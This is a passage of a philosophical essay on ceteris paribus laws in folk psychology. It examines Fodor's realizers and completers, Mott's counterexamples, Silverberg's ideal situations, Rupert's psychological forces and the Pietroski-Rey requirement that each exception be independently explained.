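The stranger infers an intention from Fodor's words and an action from the intention, and both steps need a hedge. Fodor might be lying, talking in his sleep or giving an example of a false sentence, or he might speak only Urdu and have produced the English sounds by accident. Fodor replied to the objection that the hedged claim means only that he intends to come unless he doesn't. He argued that people do use these generalizations to make predictions, and that the predictions very often come true, which would be hard to understand if the generalizations were empty.

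Fodor was right that the stranger must be relying on something with content, because "he will come unless he doesn't" is no reason to drive to an airport. But the stranger could be relying on a rough expectation that people who say such things usually turn up. That expectation is informative without being a law, so the successful meeting does not show that a hedged law is involved. Fodor also conceded that nobody can quantify how successful folk psychology is, and Christopher Gauker later questioned whether beliefs and desires account for its success.

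Fodor argued that nobody knows how the stranger could predict Fodor's movements directly from the sounds he made, without using psychology. Utterances of the same word have no acoustic property in common, so even "word" is a psychological term. Actions do not correspond to movements either. A burnt child avoids the fire, but which movements count as avoiding it depends on where the child and the fire are. In 1987 Fodor could add that engineers were unable to build a typewriter that takes dictation. They have since built good ones, though not by finding an acoustic property that all utterances of a word share. Fodor's argument supports the need for some psychological vocabulary, but not specifically for a law about beliefs and desires.

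The way the generalizations combine is a better reason to think that they have content. Hermia assumes that people prefer their rivals to do badly, and she combines this with what Demetrius believes to work out what he might do. She does not assume the stronger rule that people kill their rivals, which would be false even with a hedge. Fodor contrasted this reasoning with weather lore such as "red at night, sailor's delight", which goes straight from one observation to a forecast. Someone who understands how preferences and beliefs interact can predict behavior in situations that no proverb covers.

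### Rivers and their banks

*Psychosemantics* answers the charge that hedged generalizations are "false or vacuous" by comparing them to the geologists' claim that a meandering river erodes its outside bank. Without a hedge, the claim is false, because the river may freeze or dry up, or somebody may build a dam upstream or a concrete wall along the bank. With a hedge, it seems to mean that the river erodes its outside bank unless it doesn't. Yet the claim is plainly informative, so an open-ended hedge does not by itself make a generalization vacuous.

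Fodor used the same example against Davidson, who had contrasted psychology with sciences that can make their generalizations exact in their own vocabulary. Geologists cannot do this either, since neither "weather" nor "somebody builds a dam" is a term of geology. If a real science had to meet Davidson's standard, only basic physics would qualify. This is a good reply to the contrast, but it leaves psychology without strict laws, as Davidson had said.

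The comparison counts against any argument that relies only on the presence of a hedge. It cannot show that the belief-desire generalization is acceptable, because the headstand sentence is also hedged and is worthless. The sentence about rivers is informative because geologists know other things about rivers. They can see from a map that a river meanders without first looking at its banks. They also know that the current runs fastest near the outside of a bend, so they can predict that a concrete wall will matter and a change of the river's name will not. People know comparable things about Tom, though less exactly.

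Earman and Roberts reject the comparison for a different reason. They blame much of the literature on "misguided egalitarianism about the sciences". In their view, philosophers see that the special sciences are full of hedges, do not want to treat those sciences as second-class, and conclude that fundamental physics must have hedges too. Fodor did not draw that conclusion, but Earman and Roberts also hold that nobody has an acceptable account of how hedged laws avoid triviality in any science. If they are right, the river example only shows that geology has the same problem as psychology.

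It seems more certain that geologists tell us something about rivers than that any philosophical theory of hedges is true, and the critics cannot plausibly deny it. So the comparison shows that a hedged generalization can be informative. But critics can accept this and still deny that the generalization is a law, because they can say that the geologists are only reporting what rivers usually do.

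Fodor suggested that the hedged generalization "Other things being equal, a meandering river erodes its outside bank" means roughly that meandering rivers erode their outside banks in every world that the laws of nature allow and in which the idealizations of geology hold. This rules something out only if one knows what the idealizations are. Fodor admitted that it was probably "a long story" how hedged generalizations can be informative, and he did not propose detailed truth conditions until his exchange with Stephen Schiffer in 1991.

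### Can neurologists replace the hedge?

Fodor thought that scientists could discharge the hedge, as he called it, by stating the missing conditions in a lower-level vocabulary. An electrician can explain that no current ran through a circuit because the terminals had oxidized, and a neurologist can explain that a man no longer recognizes familiar objects because of "a cerebral accident". Psychologists cannot do the same in their own terms. When someone fails to turn up as he intended, Fodor wrote, all they can usefully say is that something must have gone wrong. But he saw no reason to doubt that the missing conditions could be stated in terms of neurology, biochemistry or, at worst, physics.

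This promise is too easy to keep if it means only that some lower-level science can explain each exception after it has happened. In *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, Loewer (2009) describes physics as complete if the laws and the physical state of an isolated system at one time determine its state at any other time, or at least the chances. If physics is complete in this sense, there is a physical explanation of why Tom stayed on the sofa and also of why he did not stand on his head, so the promise holds equally well for the headstand sentence.

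The promise would have more content if it meant that there is a condition C, definable in neurological terms, such that everyone who satisfies C acts as the generalization predicts. C could be definite without yet being known, just as "the melting point of this metal" picks out a definite temperature before anyone has measured it. But Fodor's own argument of 1974 raises a difficulty. If wanting a beer has indefinitely many possible realizers, the things that can disrupt it will be just as varied, since a lack of oxygen, for example, disables a brain but not a computer. A single condition for all creatures with desires would therefore be as unmanageable as a physical definition of money.

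The promise is more credible when it covers one kind of creature at a time. Neurologists already know that a human brain needs blood, oxygen and glucose, and that it must not be having a seizure. They can check these conditions before Tom moves, so the hedge on a generalization about human beings has some content that does not depend on the outcome. But most people who use the generalization know little neurology, so they cannot simply mean by "other things being equal" what a neurologist would put in its place.

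### How a hedged law could make content matter

Realists had complained that, on Davidson's account, the content of a desire seems to make no difference to what it causes. Fodor used hedged laws to answer this complaint in "Making Mind Matter More" (1989). *It Is What You Think* reports that he named the worry epiphobia. Fred Dretske had illustrated it with a singer whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would still break if they meant something else.

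Fodor held that a property of a cause is responsible for an effect if a causal law connects that property with effects of that kind. Laws connect the frequency of a sound with the breaking of glass, but no law connects its meaning with the breaking of glass. If the belief-desire generalization is a law, it connects wanting a beer and believing that there is one in the refrigerator with trying to get it from there. *Psychosemantics* points out that the generalization also depends on what the attitudes are about, because the same placeholder letters recur in its clauses. It applies only if the thing a person wants is the thing they believe the action will bring, so it doesn't apply to someone who wants a beer and believes that there is milk in the refrigerator.

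One objection is that a cause should be enough for its effect, but the antecedent of a hedged law is not. Fodor replied that it is enough whenever the hedge is satisfied. On an evening when nothing interferes, Tom's desire and belief are enough to make him try. Fodor thought this also distinguished the substantive claim that As cause Bs, ceteris paribus, from the empty claim that As cause Bs except when they don't.

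That reply assumes that one can say what it means for the hedge to be satisfied. If it means only that Tom got up, then his green socks also sufficed, because the hedge on "People in green socks go to the refrigerator" is satisfied whenever he gets up wearing them. So this account of mental causation cannot rescue the hedge from vacuity without an independent account of interference.

Fodor also thought that any law above basic physics must have a mechanism behind it, and for the laws of psychology he proposed a computational one. On his theory, to believe something is to have a sentence with that meaning in an inner language, stored so that it functions as a belief. The sentence has a syntax, a structure that affects what it does much as the shape of a key determines which locks it will open. Logicians have shown that rules about the shapes of symbols can, up to a point, preserve relations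 among their meanings, so a computer following such rules can go from true premises to true conclusions. Stephen Stich found it puzzling that the laws of psychology should mention content if the processes respond only to syntax. Fodor answered that a law and the mechanism that sustains it usually have to be described in different vocabularies.

This explains how processes that are not sensitive to meaning could produce behavior that fits a law about meaning. Not everyone is satisfied that meaning itself has a causal role. Bogdan, in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?* (1989), objected that the semantic content of a piece of information does not determine what makes it causally effective. Loewer describes a further difficulty, which he calls the exclusion problem. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a distinct mental event seems to have nothing left to cause. Fodor replied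 that arguments of this kind would deprive the properties of every special science of their causal role. That is a strong reason to suspect a mistake in them, since rivers do erode their banks, but it does not identify the mistake. He concluded that content is causally responsible for behavior if there are laws about content, and that whether there are such laws is an empirical question.

### What Fodor's critics accepted

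Hilary Putnam, who rejected much of Fodor's philosophy, agreed with him in the Gifford lecture *A Theory of Reference* that a special science need not have exceptionless laws.

Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a review of *Psychosemantics*, also accepted Fodor's conditions for defending folk psychology. A scientific psychology must recognize states that can be true or false, or fulfilled or frustrated; these states must have causal powers; and the generalizations of folk psychology must be largely true of them. The reviewers even thought that critics bore the burden of showing that no such science is possible. They said most critics had tried to show this without relying on hedges, by arguing that the content of a belief depends on things outside the brain, or on all the believer's other beliefs, or that natural science has no place for meaning.

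The reviewers pressed the argument about things outside the brain, which starts from a thought experiment of Putnam's. A distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is not H₂O. A person there who is an exact physical duplicate of someone on Earth has beliefs about that liquid, not about water. Fodor held that scientists should classify mental states by their causal powers, and that the duplicates' states have the same causal powers. He therefore proposed that scientific psychology use "narrow content", which the duplicates share. Narrow content is a function that gives an ordinary content once the surroundings are specified.

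Jones and colleagues suspected that states classified by narrow content would fail two of Fodor's own requirements. They are not true or false until somebody specifies the surroundings, and the generalizations of folk psychology might not be largely true of them. Stich added in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* that narrow content sorts mental states too coarsely for a serious scientific psychology. These objections matter even if the problem of the hedge has a solution, because scientists might establish a hedged law about narrow contents without showing that the everyday generalization, which is about wanting water or beer, is a law.

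## Schiffer, Fodor and Mott on when a hedged law is true, 1991 to 2007

In 1991 Stephen Schiffer argued in the journal *Mind* that there are no true psychological laws. Fodor replied in the same issue and proposed exact conditions under which a hedged law is true. He took the notion of a law for granted and asked only how hedged laws differ from strict ones, remarking that anyone who had found truth conditions for hedged laws in general "is probably in want of a long rest". Kowalenko's *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox* (2003) quotes Fodor's definitions and tests them at length.

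For the sake of argument, both men treated wanting a beer as a functional state, one that many different physical states can realize. Below, cp(A→B) means "other things being equal, A leads to B". In Tom's case, A is wanting a beer and believing there is one in the refrigerator, and B is trying to get it.

### Realizers and completers

The realizer of A in Tom, the physical state that plays A's role in him, is presumably some pattern of activity in his brain. The pattern does not guarantee that he will try to get the beer, because a stroke or a telephone call may intervene. Something else has to be in place, such as an adequate blood supply and a quiet telephone. Fodor called this further condition a completer. On his definition, a condition C is a completer for a realizer R and an effect B if

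1. R and C together are strictly sufficient for B;
2. R alone is not sufficient for B;
3. C alone is not sufficient for B.

"Strictly sufficient" means that the laws of nature allow no case in which R and C occur without B. Requirement 3 excludes conditions that would bring about B on their own. For example, electrodes that would make Tom try to reach the refrigerator whether or not he wanted a beer are not a completer.

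The simplest proposal is that cp(A→B) is true if and only if every realizer of A has a completer for B. This improves on "Tom will go unless he doesn't" because it requires a definite relation between each realizer and some further condition. Each realizer can also have its own completer, so no single condition has to cover both human brains and computers.

The proposal deals well with ordinary exceptions. If the telephone rings and Tom forgets the beer, his brain state still has a completer, even though that completer is absent this evening. Fodor called this a mere exception and thought the purpose of a hedge was to allow for such cases. An absolute exception, by contrast, is a realizer that has no completer.

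Schiffer objected that absolute exceptions are likely. If indefinitely many physical states can realize a desire, some of them probably cannot combine with anything to produce the usual action. Suppose that in one unusual person the brain state that realizes wanting a beer also blocks the circuits that start deliberate movement. No further condition could then combine with this state to make the person try to get one, unless that condition were sufficient by itself. Under the simple proposal, this one person makes the law false for everybody. Fischer Servi adds that people with that brain state would fail to act every time, not just occasionally.

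Schiffer did not think probabilities would help. Different realizers may lead to the action with different frequencies, so people who want a beer need not all have the same chance of trying to get one. He concluded that the hedged sentence has a gap ("A and … lead to B") and does not state anything that could be true or false.

Another question is how unrealistic a completer may be. Schiffer considered only combinations that the laws of nature allow. Fodor needed more, because he held that people who understand the plus sign can, other things being equal, add any two numbers, which would take unlimited memory. Kowalenko objected that if unlimited memory is acceptable, unlimited muscular strength should be too, and it would then be a law that someone who intends to swim will, other things being equal, swim faster than a dolphin. One could require that a completer also appear in the laws of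 other sciences. This would allow unlimited memory, which linguists assume when they describe an ideal speaker, but not unlimited strength, which no science routinely assumes. Kowalenko found this unsatisfactory too, since it relies on strict laws that linguistics probably does not have. The belief-desire generalization would be unaffected if impossible completers did not count, because the completers in Tom's case, an adequate blood supply and a quiet telephone, are possible.

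### Fodor's repair

Fodor accepted that there may be absolute exceptions, but he thought they were limited. A physical state realizes wanting a beer only because it does most of what wanting a beer does. If it produced almost none of the usual effects, there would be no reason to call it a desire for beer. Fodor called the set of laws with A in their antecedents the network for A. On his revised proposal, cp(A→B) is true if and only if every realizer of A either has a completer for B or has completers for many other laws in the network.

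Suppose that wanting a beer has only three realizers and appears in only two laws, and that everyone concerned believes there is beer in the refrigerator.

| Realizer of wanting a beer | Completer for trying to get one from the refrigerator? | Completer for accepting one when a friend offers it? |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | yes | yes |
| R₂ | no | yes |
| R₃ | yes | no |

On the simple proposal, R₂ makes the law about the refrigerator false and R₃ makes the law about the friend false. On the revised proposal, both laws are true if one other law counts as "many" in so small a network. R₂ is a tolerable exception to the law about the refrigerator because people with R₂ will still accept a beer in the right conditions. A state with "no" in both columns would not threaten either law, because it would not be a realizer of wanting a beer.

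Fodor worried that this was circular, since it explains what makes a hedged law true by referring to other laws. He therefore built up the network in stages, starting with strict laws. A hedged law that has absolute exceptions joins them if its realizers have completers for most or all of the strict laws. Further hedged laws can then join on the basis of the enlarged set, and so on. If there are no strict laws, Fodor suggested starting with laws that have only mere exceptions.

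Psychology would need this alternative starting point, because Fodor thought that only basic physics has strict laws, and basic physics has no terms for desires such as wanting a beer. But it is doubtful whether psychology has laws with only mere exceptions either. Neither law in the table would qualify, since each has an absolute exception. Schiffer's argument, which Fodor had accepted, suggests that any typical psychological law has one too, which would leave the construction without a starting point in psychology.

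### Thirsty people and salt

In 1992 Peter Mott published a simple counterexample to Fodor's revised proposal, the sentence "other things being equal, a thirsty person will eat salt." Thirst does not make people eat salt, so many of its realizers, perhaps all, have no completer for eating salt. But they have completers for many other laws about thirst, such as the law that thirsty people drink, so the sentence about salt is true under Fodor's proposal.

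The same problem arises for any behavior B and any mental state A whose realizers all have completers for many laws. A realizer that has a completer for B satisfies the first half of Fodor's condition, and one that lacks a completer for B satisfies the second half, so cp(A→B) is true whatever B is. For example, if the table had a column for standing on one's head, with "no" in every row, it would still follow that people who want a beer stand on their heads, other things being equal.

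Arnold Silverberg suggested an amendment in 1996. As Earman and Roberts formulate it, a realizer may lack a completer for a law only if enough other realizers have one. This gives the right results in the table. Two of the three realizers have completers for trying to get a beer from the refrigerator, and two have completers for accepting one, but none has a completer for the headstand.

Silverberg was not satisfied with the amendment because he thought "sufficiently many" was as vague as "ceteris paribus". Fischer Servi reports that Warfield made a similar complaint about Fodor's "many" in *Folk psychological ceteris paribus laws?* (1993). She replies that functional psychology has never been more precise than this and does not need to be. That seems a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness, but a more serious difficulty is that the amendment counts kinds of realizer, not people. Suppose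 99 people in 100 have R₁ and the rest each have one of fifty rare realizers. A law that holds for nearly everyone could then fail the test because the rare realizers lack completers, and a law that holds for hardly anyone could pass it.

Fischer Servi also thinks that the salt example does not count against Fodor's conditions, because they apply only to members of a network of laws, and nobody would have put the sentence about salt in the network. In her view, what makes a statement a law is a separate matter, which may involve its explanatory power and its fit with other well-founded claims. This reply is faithful to Fodor's stated aim, and it answers the salt example. But it also means that we cannot use his conditions to decide whether the belief-desire generalization is a law, because we would have to know that before we could apply them. They explain only how an existing law could survive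 certain exceptions.

Fodor also needed hedged laws for his theory of how thoughts get their content. Wallis (1994), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Psychological Explanations*, concluded that Fodor's analysis of these laws could not support that theory and did not solve Hempel's problems about provisos.

### Mott's contradiction

Mott also argued that the simple proposal contradicts itself. According to Fischer Servi, he relied on three principles that he thought any functionalist would have to accept:

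- Every hedged law has a psychological defeater. If cp(A→B) is true, there is another mental state D such that cp(A and D→not-B) is true.
- Opposite laws cannot both be true. If cp(A→B) is true, cp(A→not-B) is false.
- Whatever realizes a combined state realizes its parts. If a physical state realizes A and D together, it realizes A and it realizes D.

In Tom's case, D could be the belief that he has to drive in an hour, together with a strong wish to keep his license. People who want a beer usually try to get one, but people who want a beer and are also in state D usually do not. The contradiction then follows in six steps:

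1. Suppose that cp(A→B) is true. According to the simple proposal, every realizer of A has a completer for B.
2. The law has a defeater, so there is a state D for which cp(A and D→not-B) is true.
3. Take any realizer R of A and D together. R is also a realizer of A.
4. It follows from step 1 that R has a completer for B.
5. The same goes for every other realizer of A and D together. According to the simple proposal, cp(A and D→B) is therefore true.
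6. But cp(A and D→not-B) is true as well, and opposite laws cannot both be true.

It would thus be a law that, other things being equal, people who want a beer and have to drive try to get one, and also a law that they do not. The revised proposal is no better, because it makes almost any hedged sentence about a mental state true.

The example shows where the proposal goes wrong. A completer for Tom's desire would presumably include the absence of any strong reason to stay put, and a brain that realizes D cannot meet that condition. If no other completer is possible, the law about wanting a beer is false, because plenty of people want a beer and have to drive. If another completer is possible, the contradiction follows. For example, Tom might ignore the fact that he has to drive if he had already had several beers, and his brain state would then have a completer for getting up.

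Fischer Servi doubts two of Mott's principles. One is that every law has a psychological defeater. She cites a newborn baby that wants milk and searches for the breast. It seems that only physical causes could stop the baby, not a conflicting desire. She may be right about babies, but Mott's argument requires only one psychological defeater, not one for every law, to produce a contradiction about Tom, and Tom's belief that he has to drive is a clear case. Her objection has more force against a version of the generalization that already excludes stronger conflicting desires, because that version leaves fewer psychological defeaters.

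Fischer Servi's case against the principle about combined states comes from an observation by Marvin Minsky. A sleepy child who wants to keep building with blocks may resist sleep for a while, then suddenly kick the tower down. Another child may want a high tower but also love to see it fall, and will kick it down too. Fischer Servi suggests that both children could be in a state with the same functional role, one of conflicting desires that lead to destruction. If so, the second child's brain state might also realize the combination of wanting to build and wanting to sleep, even though that child does not want to sleep. But the two states do not seem to have the same role, because once the tower has fallen, the sleepy child goes to sleep, while the other may well start building again.

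A better objection to this principle is that one part of Tom's brain state may realize his desire for beer and another part his concern about driving. The whole state would then contain a realizer of the desire without being one, and step 3 would fail. This blocks Mott's derivation, but it does not save the simple proposal, because the same realizer can have one completer for an action and another for its opposite. Tom's desire may lead him to get up on a quiet evening but to stay on the sofa if the telephone rings in a certain way, though neither the desire nor the call would keep him there by itself. "People who want a beer stay on the sofa, other things being equal" would then pass the test too. This is close to the general objection to completers that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to James Woodward.

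### Silverberg's ideal situations

Silverberg's own solution was to give up completers and change the logic. In ordinary deductive logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. But someone who hears that Tom wants a beer will expect him to get up, and will withdraw that conclusion on hearing that Tom has to drive. Researchers in artificial intelligence had developed nonmonotonic logics for this kind of everyday reasoning, in which new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

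Earman and Roberts describe Silverberg's proposed truth condition, which uses Lewis's idea that some possible situations are more similar to the actual world than others. Under this condition, a hedged law cp(A→B) is true if, among the possible situations in which A holds and conditions are suitably ideal, B holds in all those most similar to the actual world.

In the most ideal situations in which Tom wants a beer, he does not have to drive, and he gets up. In the most ideal situations in which he wants a beer but has to drive, he stays put. So cp(A→B) and cp(A and D→not-B) are both true, and cp(A and D→B) is false. These results match common sense and avoid Mott's contradiction.

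The account's weakness is that it leaves unspecified which situations are ideal. Chemists can describe an ideal gas exactly, as one whose molecules take up no space and interact only by contact, and they have theories of how real gases differ from it. Fischer Servi asks what the corresponding description of a person who wants something would be. Presumably the person may also want to wear a red hat but must not be afraid of competition, if that fear would keep them from acting. Such a description requires telling harmless states from harmful ones, which is what the hedge left unexplained. Experimenters also cannot easily put someone into the ideal condition. Mott thought that manipulating people's intentions in an experiment was a practically unsolvable problem. Earman and Roberts object more generally that giving a sentence truth conditions does not show how anyone could test it.

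Silverberg replied to the worry about similarity that people could not reason about the world without some such ordering of possibilities. Fischer Servi answered that this does not make hedged generalizations laws, since they might only be "astute pragmatic principles". The available logics also had gaps. In some, it did not follow from "angry people are aggressive" that angry people in red hats are aggressive. And if shy people are not aggressive, these logics left open whether someone both angry and shy is aggressive, unless somebody first decided which trait takes priority.

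### Rupert's psychological forces

Robert Rupert, who wrote about realizers and completers in 2007, proposed in 2008 that hedged laws have no exceptions. The proposal appears in the article that lists the ways Tom's plan can fail. Rupert compares hedged laws to the law of gravitation. The earth pulls on a thrown baseball whatever other forces are acting, and the ball's path depends on how all the forces combine. In the same way, he suggests, wanting a beer always produces the same psychological force, and believing that there is one in the refrigerator always produces another. Together these forces usually make a person try to get the beer.

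If Tom has to drive, other forces also act and the result changes, but no law has failed. This also avoids Mott's contradiction, because the desire makes the same contribution whether or not Tom has to drive, so there are no opposite laws about what it does. If Tom has a stroke, however, the law for combining psychological forces does fail on Rupert's view, because it would require Tom's body to do something that conflicts with physics. The physical law for combining forces holds with a stronger kind of necessity and takes precedence.

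One drawback of Rupert's account is that the belief-desire generalization is no longer a law, since it describes a regularity that results from several laws acting together. Another is that the exceptions have moved to the law of combination, which now fails in an open-ended range of cases. To explain these failures, Rupert has to introduce a weaker form of necessity, which he leaves unexplained. He admits that this may be a disappointment, but replies that "all explanation must somewhere run dry".

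It is also unclear how to detect a psychological force independently of what people do. This was already the weak point in the comparison between desires and Newtonian forces. Rupert would identify psychological forces using Lewis's method, by their roles in a complete psychological theory, but nobody has such a theory yet.

### Explanation without laws

Schiffer thought none of this was necessary, because psychological explanation does not depend on laws. As Fischer Servi describes his view, a hedged sentence of folk psychology expresses an expectation rather than stating a fact. Someone who says that people generally try to get what they want is expressing how confident they are that a person will do so in a given case. This would be enough to account for the example of the stranger in Arizona.

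Schiffer held that the apparent laws of cognitive science describe mechanisms, which are like computer programs. A program is neither true nor false. It either runs as it should or something prevents it from doing so, but one can still use it to predict what a machine will do and to explain how the machine did it. On this account, the hedge refers to possible malfunctions.

The statement that Tom's brain runs a certain program is true or false, even though the program itself is neither. The same goes for the statement that the program will lead him to the refrigerator unless something malfunctions, which looks very much like a hedged law. Silverberg objected that Schiffer therefore still had to explain the hedge. Fischer Servi replied that a malfunction needs no conceptual explanation, because if a system does not do what its program prescribes, we can explain the difference by dropping the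 assumption that all its components are working properly. This is a good answer when an engineer has the program and can inspect the components. But nobody has a copy of Tom's program, so a psychologist who sees him stay on the sofa cannot yet tell whether something malfunctioned or the theory about how he works is mistaken.

Fischer Servi concludes that Schiffer's and Fodor's positions both survive. That is too generous to Fodor's truth conditions, which either make the sentence about salt true or depend on a prior decision about which sentences are laws. Fodor's broader claim that psychology has hedged laws is more defensible, and even Mott did not deny it. Schiffer was right about the simple proposal, as Fodor conceded, but the failure of one definition does not show that hedged sentences have no truth conditions. Schiffer's claim that explanation can do without laws does not depend on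 that argument.

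## The requirement that every exception be explained, and the case that it is too weak, 1995 to 2004

Fodor had tried to say exactly when a hedged law is true. In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey took up an easier problem, which was to find a condition that guarantees a hedged law is not vacuous, even if nobody can list what its hedge excludes. Their condition requires an explanation whenever the law fails. If Tom wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator but stays on the sofa, something must explain why he stayed, and it must also explain something else.

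Silva (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and the Human Sciences*, quotes their comparison of hedges to "cheques written on the bank of independent theories". Someone who writes a cheque need not have the cash in hand, but the bank has to pay when somebody presents it. Similarly, a psychologist may say "other things being equal" without listing the other things, as long as neurology or some other theory can explain each exception. If no theory can, the hedge was worthless from the start. This requirement is weaker than Fodor's demand for completers because it covers only actual exceptions, and the explanations can come afterwards.

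### The three conditions

Earman and Roberts restate the proposal in detail. Slightly simplified, cp(A→B) is true and not vacuous if

1. A and B are properties of a kind that can appear in laws;
2. whenever A occurs without B, some independent fact explains why B did not occur, either alone or together with the law;
3. there is at least one actual case of A in which either the law helps to explain why B occurred or an independent fact explains why it did not.

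Condition 1 excludes artificial properties such as "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Condition 3 excludes laws that have neither instances nor exceptions, though Pietroski and Rey left open whether to keep this condition. They claimed only that meeting the conditions is enough to make a hedged law acceptable, not that every acceptable hedged law meets them.

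Condition 2 depends mainly on the meaning of "independent". A fact is independent of the failure if it also explains something else that neither follows logically from the failure nor depends on it causally. Suppose that Tom stays on the sofa because he has had a stroke. The blocked artery explains why he does not try to get up, but it also explains a dark area on his brain scan and the weakness in his left arm. Neither of these follows logically from his staying on the sofa or was caused by it. The stroke is therefore a legitimate excuse for the generalization's failure.

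Suppose no scan shows anything unusual, and a defender of the generalization says Tom must have wanted to rest more than he wanted a beer. If this desire explains only why he stayed put, it fails condition 2. But if Tom had been yawning and had turned down an invitation an hour earlier because he was tired, the desire would explain those facts too, and it would pass. So the condition excludes only explanations invented to account for the exception, whether they are neurological or psychological.

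Strictly speaking, condition 2 is about which facts exist, not what anyone knows. A real desire to rest would almost certainly have some other effect, if only on Tom's thoughts, so it could satisfy the condition even if no observer could tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the explaining factor as "independently confirmable", which is closer to how scientists proceed. By that standard, Neptune explained the odd path of Uranus better than dust and weak batteries explained Ehrenhaft's results, because astronomers could see Neptune through a telescope.

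The proposal fits how people treat excuses in ordinary life, but it deals only with the exceptions and requires almost nothing of the law.

### Spheres, kangaroos and charged particles

Earman and Roberts tested the conditions on the sentence "other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity". A glass marble is spherical and does not conduct electricity. Its molecular structure explains why not, and also some of its other properties, such as how it responds to heat, so condition 2 is satisfied. The same goes for rubber balls and every other sphere that does not conduct. Condition 1 is satisfied because shape and conductivity are respectable properties. Condition 3 is also satisfied because it accepts an explained failure in place of a success, so a sentence could pass the test without being right about any case.

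Gerhard Schurz gave a more vivid example in 2002, the generalization that if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo. Suppose a woman in Salzburg looks to the right and sees a parked van. The van explains why she sees no kangaroo, and it also explains why a cyclist has just swerved into the road. Everyone else who looks to the right and sees no kangaroo will also have something else there, and it will have had other effects too.

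James Woodward's example, from the same year, is that all charged particles accelerate at *n* meters per second squared, where *n* is any number one chooses. If *n* is 10 and a particle accelerates at 3, its mass and the forces on it explain why it accelerates at 3 rather than 10, and the sources of those forces also affect other particles nearby. The sentence therefore meets the requirement. The same sentence with 20 in place of 10 also meets it, although no particle can accelerate at both rates at once. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* reports that Woodward used the same kind of example against completers, along with the sentence that all human beings speak French.

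Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, anticipate the defense that condition 1 excludes such examples because seeing a kangaroo hardly belongs in a natural law. They begin with the sentence "White substances are safe to eat." Many are, and chemists can explain why the others are not. To meet the objection that whiteness is not a real property, they replace "white substances" with "compounds containing hydrogen", since being a hydrogen compound is as good a scientific property as any. Hydrogen cyanide is an exception, but its toxicity is well understood, so the sentence still passes.

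### Schurz's result

Schurz had already shown in 2001 that these examples are not isolated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his result, the conditions amount to little more than an assumption that B has causes. One can reconstruct the reasoning in five steps:

1. Choose any type of event B such that, whenever B occurs or fails to occur, there is a deterministic cause of this, and one can identify the cause independently.
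2. Choose any A that has no strict connection with B. In other words, no strict law states that A always brings B with it or that A always excludes B.
3. Consider any case of A. If B occurs, the case agrees with the law and needs no excuse.
4. If B does not occur, step 1 guarantees that something caused its absence and that one can identify this cause independently. The case then has a legitimate excuse.
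5. Every case of A therefore either agrees with the law or has an excuse, so cp(A→B) passes.

The reasoning does not assume that A has any effect on B, and it works equally well for any other A that satisfies step 2. Step 1 covers both B and its absence, so "other things being equal, A leads to not-B" also passes.

Step 2 is needed because of cases like "other things being equal, a person who is asleep is awake". Being asleep (A) itself rules out being awake (B), so there may be no separate fact that explains the exception.

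Schurz concluded that hedged laws, understood in this way, are "almost vacuous". They are not completely vacuous, because step 1 can fail. A radium atom may or may not decay in the next century, and according to the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines which. If it does not decay, no hidden cause explains the exception, so "other things being equal, radium atoms decay within a century" fails the test. The test, which is too lenient in other fields, is therefore too strict for the study of random processes.

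It is easy to build a psychological example on this plan:

*People who want tea sneeze, other things being equal.*

Wanting tea is as respectable a property as wanting a beer, and sneezing is a well-studied reflex. Suppose that Anna wants tea and does not sneeze. Sneezes usually start when something irritates the lining of the nose, and nothing is irritating hers. Her healthy nose also explains why she can smell the toast, which is neither implied nor caused by her not sneezing. Her case therefore satisfies conditions 2 and 3, and the same explanation, or a very similar one, will cover everybody else who wants tea and does not sneeze. So "people who want tea sneeze, other things being equal" passes. "People who want tea do not sneeze, other things being equal" also passes, since those who do sneeze have colds or have been near a cat.

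Two opposite laws cannot both be true, so the conditions do not guarantee truth. Pietroski and Rey could answer that they promised only to save hedged laws from vacuity, and that the sentence about tea does exclude something, since it rules out a sneeze failing to occur for no reason. This is correct, but it gives very little to an intentional realist, who wants the belief-desire generalization to describe what beliefs and desires do. If that generalization is non-vacuous only in the way the sentence about tea is, it implies no more than that people's actions have causes.

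The demand for independent explanations still has a point despite this result. If Tom stayed on the sofa and there was no reason for it, most people would think that the generalization had failed. An account of hedged laws could therefore keep the demand as one requirement among others, though the counterexamples show that meeting it is not enough.

### Making the antecedent matter

Earman and Roberts thought that the examples all arose because the conditions do not require A to be relevant to B. Being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity, and wanting tea has nothing to do with sneezing.

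An obvious repair is to delete "alone" from condition 2, which allows an independent fact to explain the failure "either alone or together with the law", so that A must help to explain the failure. The sentence about spheres would then no longer pass, because the marble's shape does not help to explain why it does not conduct. The sentence about tea would also be excluded, because Anna's desire for tea does not help to explain why she did not sneeze.

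This works well for some failures of the belief-desire generalization. Suppose Tom has given up drinking and takes a sudden craving for beer as a warning to stay away from the kitchen. His desire for a beer is then part of why he stays on the sofa. But it plays no such part if he has had a stroke. The stroke would have kept him there whether or not he wanted a beer, and it explains his failure to move by itself. The repair would therefore disqualify the generalization because of the sort of catastrophe that the hedge was supposed to cover. Even Tom's need to drive in an hour may be enough by itself to explain why he leaves the beer alone.

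The repair excludes strokes, which the hedge ought to allow for, and it also admits some of the bad examples. One is "other things being equal, a charged particle in an electric field accelerates at 10 meters per second squared", whose figure is too arbitrary for a law. An electron between two charged plates will usually accelerate at a very different rate, and its charge is part of the explanation. The sentence passes because its antecedent helps to explain the failure.

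A better idea is to require that A be relevant to B in general, and to leave each particular failure to whatever explains it. Wanting a beer usually makes people more likely to get one, even though it is irrelevant to what a man does during a stroke. Earman and Roberts doubted that anyone could define this kind of relevance without circularity. They thought that we understand it only through our notion of a law, and that "relevant" might mean "connected by a hedged law". They found it very unattractive to treat relevance as a basic notion that needs no explanation.

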